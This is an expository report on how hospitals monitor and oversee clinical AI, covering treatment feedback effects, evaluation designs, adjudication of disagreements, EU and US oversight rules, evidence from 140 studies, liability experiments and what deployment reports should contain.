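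Schinkel and colleagues hid the model's output from clinicians, so their study shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring but does not show what happens once staff act on the predictions. Some studies of monitoring methods linked changes in the data to retraining. This is useful for designing a monitoring system but does not establish that the approach works in live care.

### When a working system seems to get worse

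Once staff act on an alert, the patient's outcome no longer shows what would have happened without it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of deteriorating. In a silent deployment, 40 of them deteriorate, so the positive predictive value is 40%. After launch, staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of these events, so the apparent predictive value falls to 20%. The hospital could mistake this drop for a decline in the model's performance, when it happened because the alerts helped staff prevent 20 patients from deteriorating.

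Sensitivity also seems to fall. If another 10 patients in each period deteriorated without triggering an alert, the model flagged 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorated before launch (80%), but only 20 of the 30 who deteriorated afterwards (67%).

A model that really has got worse can produce the same result.

| Situation | Risk without treatment | Effect of treatment | Flagged patients who deteriorate |
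|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | 40% | No treatment prompted by the model | 40 of 100 |
| Live use, and the system works | 40% | Prevents half of the events | 20 of 100 |
| Live use, but the model has drifted and staff have stopped responding | 20% | Prevents none | 20 of 100 |

If a hospital's system moved from the second situation to the third, its predictive value would not change, so a steady predictive value does not prove that the system still works.

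Retraining the model on these outcomes could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like these have a 20% risk, because that was the rate among those who were treated. If the alert threshold were 30%, the model would stop flagging them, they would go untreated, and their risk would return to 40%. El Arab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

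Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a test, flagged patients will be diagnosed more often than equally ill patients who weren't tested.

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation where it is feasible. In the example, the hospital could show staff the alerts for a random half of 200 flagged patients and hide the rest. About 20 of the 100 patients whose alerts were shown would deteriorate, compared with 40 of the 100 whose alerts were hidden. The hidden-alert group would show that the model still identifies patients with a 40% risk, and the difference between the groups would show that the alerts reduce deterioration by an estimated 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 32). Hiding alerts is hard to justify once a hospital is confident that they prevent harm. It is easier to defend for a new system, or where staff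 cannot respond to every alert.

In a staggered rollout, every ward eventually gets the system. The hospital turns it on in different wards on different dates, ideally in random order. The wards still waiting, where the system runs silently, serve as the comparison, much as Kaiser Permanente's waiting hospitals did. The comparison ends when the last ward starts, so this method can measure the initial benefit but not drift two years later. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes routine monitoring that can trigger a more rigorous study when necessary, so a hospital would not have to run a permanent trial.

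Expert review of a sample of records can help when the AI's task is to identify a condition that is already present. A panel can judge whether a patient had a fracture or signs of sepsis when the AI gave its answer, whatever happened after treatment. Predictions of future events still need a comparison group, because a panel cannot tell whether a particular treated patient would have deteriorated the next day without treatment.

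### Who was right when staff and the AI disagreed

An investigation often starts with cases in which staff and the AI gave different answers. In the record-abstraction study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, human error explained nearly half of the disagreements, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an AI error.

Suppose the AI and a human abstractor disagree on 100 of 1,000 items. If the hospital treats the human answers as correct, the AI's estimated accuracy is 90%. Adjudicators then find that the human was wrong on 45 of the 100 and the AI on the other 55, which raises the estimate to 94.5%. If they also check 90 of the 900 agreements and find two shared errors, there are probably about 20 in total, which lowers the estimate to about 92.5%. Because the sample is small, the true number of shared errors could be anywhere from about two to 70, so the hospital would need to check more agreements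 before relying on the 92.5% estimate.

Adjudication takes experts' time, and the choice of cases affects what they find. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations held between patients' therapy sessions, warns that occasional clinician review is likely to miss important kinds of failure, while reviewing every message would exhaust the reviewers. It recommends looking for evidence that reviews lead to changes, such as new decision thresholds or different responses from the AI. It also suggests looking for growing agreement between automated and human evaluation. That is weaker evidence, because the two could come to share the same mistakes.

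Disagreements between clinicians and AI can reveal problems with how a hospital introduces AI, as well as faults in the model. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* describes how an NHS trust studied cases in which clinicians and fracture-detection software disagreed, and used the lessons to write a checklist for later projects. The checklist covers areas such as staffing, procurement and monitoring. The trust has since tried it on chest imaging projects, but has not validated it independently.

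### Correcting or stopping a system

In the imaging deployment that Cook and colleagues studied, monitoring led staff to change the system. Routing rules determined which images the software received. Changes to the routing, the characteristics of the images and the technical design all made the system less stable, and technical failures created extra work. Staff responded by modifying the routing rules, troubleshooting the technical faults and replacing a model.

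A radiologist who checked only the AI's results would have struggled to diagnose a routing problem, which retraining the model would not have fixed. An image that never reached the software would have no result to check, and an image of the wrong type could produce an error that looked like a flaw in the model.

Hospitals can decide in advance how to respond to particular signals. The examples below are illustrative.

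| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results stop reaching a model that depends on them | Suspend the alerts until the data return |
| The number of alerts doubles after a software update | Go back to the earlier version and compare the two on the same patients |
| The apparent predictive value falls slowly | Check for an effect of treatment before changing the model |
| Errors are concentrated in one group of patients | Stop using the system for that group, or have a clinician review every case |

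Published guidance gives hospitals little help in choosing the exact thresholds. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring, but found that thresholds for action and corrections were poorly standardised. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and the only guideline offered limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use.

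Suspending a system too quickly can also harm patients. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, turning off the alerts because the predictive value had fallen would lead to 20 more patients deteriorating. Staff also need to be able to work without the software. A screening programme that adopted AITIC's strategy, in which no radiologist reads low-scoring mammograms, would need nearly three times as many readings from the day it turned the AI off. Unless it had planned for this, it might have to choose between keeping a faulty system and a long delay for every woman.

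### How many hospitals monitor their AI

In the US, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to the government office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025). Most of these hospitals reported checking it. Healthcare Dive reports ASTP's figures, while *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives lower figures for the same year.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | ASTP, reported by Healthcare Dive | *Adoption of Machine Learning* |
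|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 70.7% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 56.9% |
| Monitored after launch | 79% | 58.1% |

The difference probably depends on how many of its models a hospital had to evaluate to be counted. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models, and the lower figures seem to be based on that stricter test. A hospital that evaluates its sepsis alerts but not its other nine models would count only under the looser definition.

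In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them locally for bias. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run local tests. However, about 79% of the hospitals using predictive models got at least some of them from their electronic records supplier. A hospital that buys a model may assume that the supplier has tested it, but the Epic Sepsis Model shows why that is risky.

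These are hospitals' own answers, and "monitored after launch" could mean daily checks or one review a year. The answers also cover only predictive AI. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which uses a 2025 survey, generative AI has since become more common than predictive AI. A hospital that monitors its risk scores well may not monitor its AI-drafted notes at all.

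*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) gives a much bleaker account. It describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, but doesn't name the review's authors or journal. According to Yesil, nearly all the studies had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. From this, he concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

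The finding does not support that conclusion, because a paper about building and launching a system may not mention the committee that reviews it every month, or may appear before the first review. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in AI projects, found that selective reporting often hid how much and for how long they were involved. The RAPIDx AI trial, described in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, is also a counterexample, since it collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment.

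Still, it is concerning that none of the 12 studies described continuing oversight. If most hospitals had an effective process, some of these studies would probably have mentioned it. Evans (2026) suggests one reason they didn't, which is that none of the frameworks in that review proposed involving health professionals in surveillance after launch. A team could therefore follow them without setting up such a process or thinking to report one. The survey answers and the published studies are compatible if many hospitals monitor their models through technical staff or vendors, with no formal role for the clinicians who use them.

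### Who is responsible for acting

Nearly three-quarters of US hospitals told ASTP that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more, according to Healthcare Dive. Sharing the work makes sense because a data scientist may not recognise a dangerous recommendation, and a nurse cannot see a trend across the hospital. But each group may assume another will act.

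*Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), divides human oversight into four "loops". In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the system. The other three loops cover its use, and the last column of the table below applies them to an alert system that has started to miss patients on one ward.

| Loop | Responsibility | Response to the missed patients |
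|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Interpreting each output and accepting, changing or overriding it | A nurse treats a patient who had no alert and reports the miss |
| Governance | Deciding which systems to use, where, and on what evidence | A committee decides whether the ward can keep using the alerts |
| Learning | Monitoring performance, detecting drift and managing updates | Analysts compare wards, find the cause and test a correction |

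AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because clinicians have limited information during a consultation and train in medicine rather than computing. It wants institutions to share the responsibility and to supervise systems continuously, especially those that keep learning after launch. The American Medical Association has taken a similar position. Its new issue brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

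The hospital still has to act quickly on the faults its monitoring finds. If only a committee that meets once a month can suspend the alerts, a fault that analysts find the day after a meeting could affect patients for another four weeks. A hospital can avoid this by giving a named person on each shift the authority to turn the system off immediately, and leaving the committee to decide when it is safe to turn it back on.

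## What rules require of human oversight and what studies test

European law will require hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk AI to trained people with real authority, but for medical devices this duty does not start until August 2028. Until then, much of what regulators have published about human oversight is advice. Neither the law nor the advice sets a minimum share of AI errors that a reviewer must catch.

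### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it has special rules for systems it treats as high-risk. AI-enabled medical devices remain in that group, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

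- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26(2) separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*EU AI Act human oversight*). The developer and the hospital must make oversight possible, but neither provision places a duty on the individual clinician, whose obligations come from professional rules and negligence law.

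The requirement on automation bias is weak, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in using AI, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. An inspector can easily check that a manual warns about automation bias, but testing whether the warning works would require giving clinicians cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

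In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage.

Systems already on the market at that point are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could buy a mammography product in 2027 and use it for years without either article applying. That depends largely on whether updates to the AI model count as significant changes. The maker of the software used in PRAIM updated its models three times in under two years.

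The rules could also change again before 2028. The Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing also describes a pending proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

Developers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The duty was stricter before the July amendment, when they had to ensure that their staff knew enough.

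### US policy and WHO guidance

In the US, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the FDA regulates decision-support software. Under federal law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, listed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's guidance. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The criteria are binding, but the FDA's interpretation of them, last revised on 29 January 2026, is not.

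Small differences between products can change how the FDA regulates them. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary clinical data, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software can summarise a radiologist's findings and propose a diagnosis for the radiologist to finalise, but if it analyses the image to produce those findings, it is a device. By that reasoning, software that drafts X-ray reports from the images is a device, even though a radiologist signs every report.

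The FDA used to treat most software for urgent decisions as failing the third criterion. According to National Law Review, it now considers urgency and the level of automation mainly under the fourth, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency has moved automation bias there too. The change makes sense because a doctor with two minutes to act has little chance to review anything independently.

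However, the fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, which they may not do in practice. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians could read the passages behind each AI answer, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Software could meet the criterion, avoid FDA review and still mislead its users in this way.

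The FDA's guiding principles for machine-learning devices emphasise the performance of the human-AI team, and the World Health Organization, in its guidance on large multimodal models, calls for qualified professionals to be involved in their use. Strong and colleagues cite both documents, neither of which is binding, as evidence that regulators expect clinicians and AI to work together.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | What they have to do |
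|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Developer | Make it possible to understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Hospital | Assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Developer and hospital | Support staff's knowledge of AI |
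| US criteria for decision support | Binding now | Developer | Let clinicians review the basis for recommendations, or accept regulation as a device |
| FDA guidance and principles | Advice | Mainly the developer | Follow the FDA's reading of the criteria and consider how clinician and AI perform together |
| WHO guidance | Advice | Those who develop, deploy and use the models | Manage risks throughout the system's life, be transparent and involve qualified professionals |

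### What 140 studies measured

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together in healthcare, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 covered diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administration, with some studies in more than one group. Only 11 of the 140 had designs focused on implementation.

The table compares the main demands in the rules with the closest evidence in the review.

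| What the rules ask for | What the 140 studies offer |
|---|---|
| Good performance by the clinician and AI together | 86 compared people with and without AI, and 36 of the diagnostic ones also tested the AI alone |
| Awareness of automation bias | 57 measured trust, six of them with calibration measures |
| Training for overseers | 35 identified training as a condition for success |
| Power to override the AI | 11 proposed ways to contest or override its output |
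| Continued monitoring | Six proposed it |

The last two rows are counts of recommendations, so they do not show that overriding or monitoring worked. The first row is more encouraging, but only studies that test the AI alone can show whether the clinician improves on its performance.

Calibration measures show whether people trust the AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Most of the 57 studies instead asked participants how much they trusted the system, although 17 observed their behavior. Self-reported trust can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, average trust fell only slightly while the AI's accuracy fell sharply. If surveyed trust rises after a launch, the system may be good, or staff may have stopped checking it.

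### Why 86% positive is not a success rate

Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported positive findings. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how well such systems work, because each study chose its own outcomes. A study could be positive because radiologists found more fractures or because nurses liked the software. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four measured patients' clinical outcomes in real care.

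Many of the positive studies also had no comparison with people working alone. The review's count of results includes 87 comparative studies (86 elsewhere in the review), and 76 of them were positive. More than a third of all positive findings (45) therefore came from studies that could not show whether AI had improved on ordinary practice.

Counting studies also gives a small laboratory test the same weight as a trial with 100,000 patients, and it reduces mixed results to a single label. In the AITIC trial, the AI strategy detected 15% more cancers but failed the trial's test for recalls. A screening programme needs to know both results, and labelling the trial positive or negative would leave one out.

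Publication bias can raise the percentage too. Suppose researchers complete 200 evaluations and half have positive results. If they publish 90 of the 100 positive ones but only 15 of the others, about 86% of the published studies will be positive. Nobody knows whether the real bias is close to that large. Strong and colleagues did not formally assess publication bias, but they think the literature probably over-represents positive findings.

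Finally, most of the evidence comes from diagnostic tasks, often in controlled settings. A radiologist who performs well with AI on a set of test scans may do worse on a night shift, with the phone ringing and patients waiting. The 86% figure shows that researchers have often found some benefit from AI, but it doesn't measure how often a deployed system helps patients or how often its reviewers catch a dangerous error.

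### Responsibility without control

Accountability came up in 27 of the studies, and 13 held that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Two noted that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence that decision. Strong and colleagues call this a responsibility-control mismatch.

AI-drafted summaries can leave clinicians approving statements they had no time to check. An average summary at Mount Sinai has about 60 factual statements, which would take five minutes to check at five seconds each. If a hospital allows two minutes, the clinician can check only 24 statements, but their signature approves all 60, including any wrong dose among those left unchecked. The vendor decides how long the draft is and whether it links to its sources, and the hospital decides how many drafts the clinician has to sign that day.

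The same thing happens with risk alerts. The vendor or hospital chooses the threshold, and a nurse who receives 40 false alarms in a shift may dismiss a real one. Investigators can easily find the nurse's click in the log, but a committee may have set the low threshold two years earlier.

There are still good reasons to hold clinicians responsible. They can examine the patient, ask questions and notice facts that the software never received. Patients also need someone who will make a decision and explain it. A clinician who could blame the AI for every mistake would have less reason to check its output. According to some studies in the review, AI is also not yet reliable or explainable enough to take over responsibility.

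But making clinicians responsible does not give them the ability to detect errors. If a summary leaves out an allergy and the record is hard to search, the threat of a lawsuit will not help the clinician find it. Putting the responsibility on clinicians may even let the hospital and vendor avoid paying for a better design. Sharing responsibility gives each of them a reason to fix the part they control. The hospital would answer for workload, training and access to the evidence, the vendor for defects and for what it disclosed about the system's errors, and the clinician for judgements that a competent person could have made with the information and time available.

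Sharing liability is difficult because it requires working out who caused the harm. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 disputes over AI systems for diagnosing children's diseases, using judicial documents and expert appraisals. It attributed seven to faults in the algorithm, seven to the way hospitals or physicians used it, two to biased training data and one to a combination. It concluded that liability had fallen on the wrong party in 11 of the 17, for example when a hospital was held liable for a defect in the algorithm, or a developer for staff's mistakes in using it.

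These figures warrant caution because the sample is tiny, the researchers themselves judged that liability was misplaced, and the paper sorts all 17 disputes by the cause of misdiagnosis although it says that only 12 concerned misdiagnosis. Still, the disputes suggest that dividing liability fairly requires good records of what the AI produced and what the clinician saw and changed.

### How mock jurors assign blame

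An experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested whether the order of reading affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint that appears to report the same study, describes the scenario. A radiologist reads a brain scan that the AI has correctly flagged as abnormal, but concludes that there is no bleeding. The patient is given a clot-dissolving drug, suffers irreversible brain damage and sues.

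Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the result. Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading. This difference is relative, so if 50 of every 100 participants sided with the patient after two readings, for example, just under 75 would do so after one.

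The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the difference in procedure. They may have seen the second reading as a sign of care. It may not reduce mistakes, since the two experiments described earlier on judging first found no clear gain in accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect its radiologists from lawsuits without making patients safer. Where the hospital chooses the reading order, the radiologist's legal risk depends on the hospital's choice.

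In an earlier experiment, information about the AI's reliability also affected whether participants sided with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half did when both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed. That fell to a third when they learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of AI-cleared scans that contain the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, warns of an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something the AI detected.

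Treatment decisions may attract blame in a similar way. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* used a scenario in which chemotherapy harms a patient with ovarian cancer. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose and whether the physician accepted the advice. They tested three groups, including German physicians and German members of the public, and conclude that following the AI can reduce perceived liability.

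Together, these experiments suggest that a clinician who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong may face more blame than one who made the same mistake without AI advice. A clinician worried about being sued might therefore accept a recommendation they think is wrong, even though oversight is meant to get them to reject it.

These were judgements of short written scenarios, without the expert witnesses and argument of a real trial, so they are weak evidence of how a court would rule. They are better evidence of how people react to a doctor disagreeing with a machine. Clinicians may anticipate that reaction and adjust their behaviour, whether or not courts share it.

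### What a deployment report needs to contain

Two hospitals can publish the same results and have very different oversight. For example, each might process 10,000 cases with a yes-or-no answer and report that clinicians overrode the AI 300 times and that 300 errors remained.

| Per 10,000 cases | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Errors after review | 300 | 300 |
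| AI errors before review | 500 | 200 |
| AI errors that clinicians corrected | 250 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that clinicians overturned | 50 | 200 |
| Effect of review | 200 fewer errors | 100 more errors |

Clinicians at both hospitals caught half of the AI's errors, so even the detection rate would not distinguish them. A reader needs the number of AI errors before review to see that Hospital A's reviewers helped and Hospital B's did harm, and the number of wrongful overrides to see why. To get these figures, each hospital has to adjudicate disagreements and a sample of agreements, as described in the previous section.

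The report also has to state how many cases clinicians saw and how the hospital chose them. If clinicians saw a random 1,000 of the 10,000 cases and caught half the errors in them, they caught only about 5% of all the AI's errors. The report should include review time too, because another hospital may copy the arrangement with half the staff. The median alone is not enough, since clinicians could have approved hundreds of cases in two seconds each even if the median was 30 seconds.

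For escalations, the report should give the number of cases the AI passed to a person, how many of those needed it, and how many the AI should have passed on but did not. A low escalation rate could mean that the AI is competent or that it fails to detect cases it cannot handle. The report should also describe who has the authority to stop the system, at what hours, and how they use it. If they have ever stopped the system, the report should state how long it took from the first warning to the shutdown.

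The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline (Vasey et al., 2022) already covers part of this. It applies to early studies of AI decision support in live care, which come between silent testing and a large trial.

| What readers need | What DECIDE-AI asks for |
|---|---|
| Cases processed, cases seen and how the hospital chose them | How often people used the system and whether they followed the intended workflow |
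| Review time | No separate item |
| AI errors before and after review | Significant errors and how often they occurred, but not separate totals before and after review |
| Wrongful overrides | How far users agreed with the AI and why they departed from it, but not who was right |
| Escalations, including missed ones | No separate item |
| Authority to stop the system | How the final decision was reached and by whom, but not who can switch the system off |

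DECIDE-AI also calls for details missing from the list above, including how users learned the system, how usable they found it and what changed in the software during the study. These details help explain a result. For example, if reviewers missed half the errors in the first month and a fifth in the sixth, the average would be misleading.

The gaps are understandable in a guideline for early studies, because these studies may have too few patients to estimate how often rare errors occur. The gaps matter more once a hospital uses the system routinely.

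PRAIM is one of the most thoroughly reported deployments, but it does not yet show whether radiologists were right to reject alerts. Finding that out will take years of follow-up. PRAIM could easily have named the person at each site who could suspend the software, but it does not.
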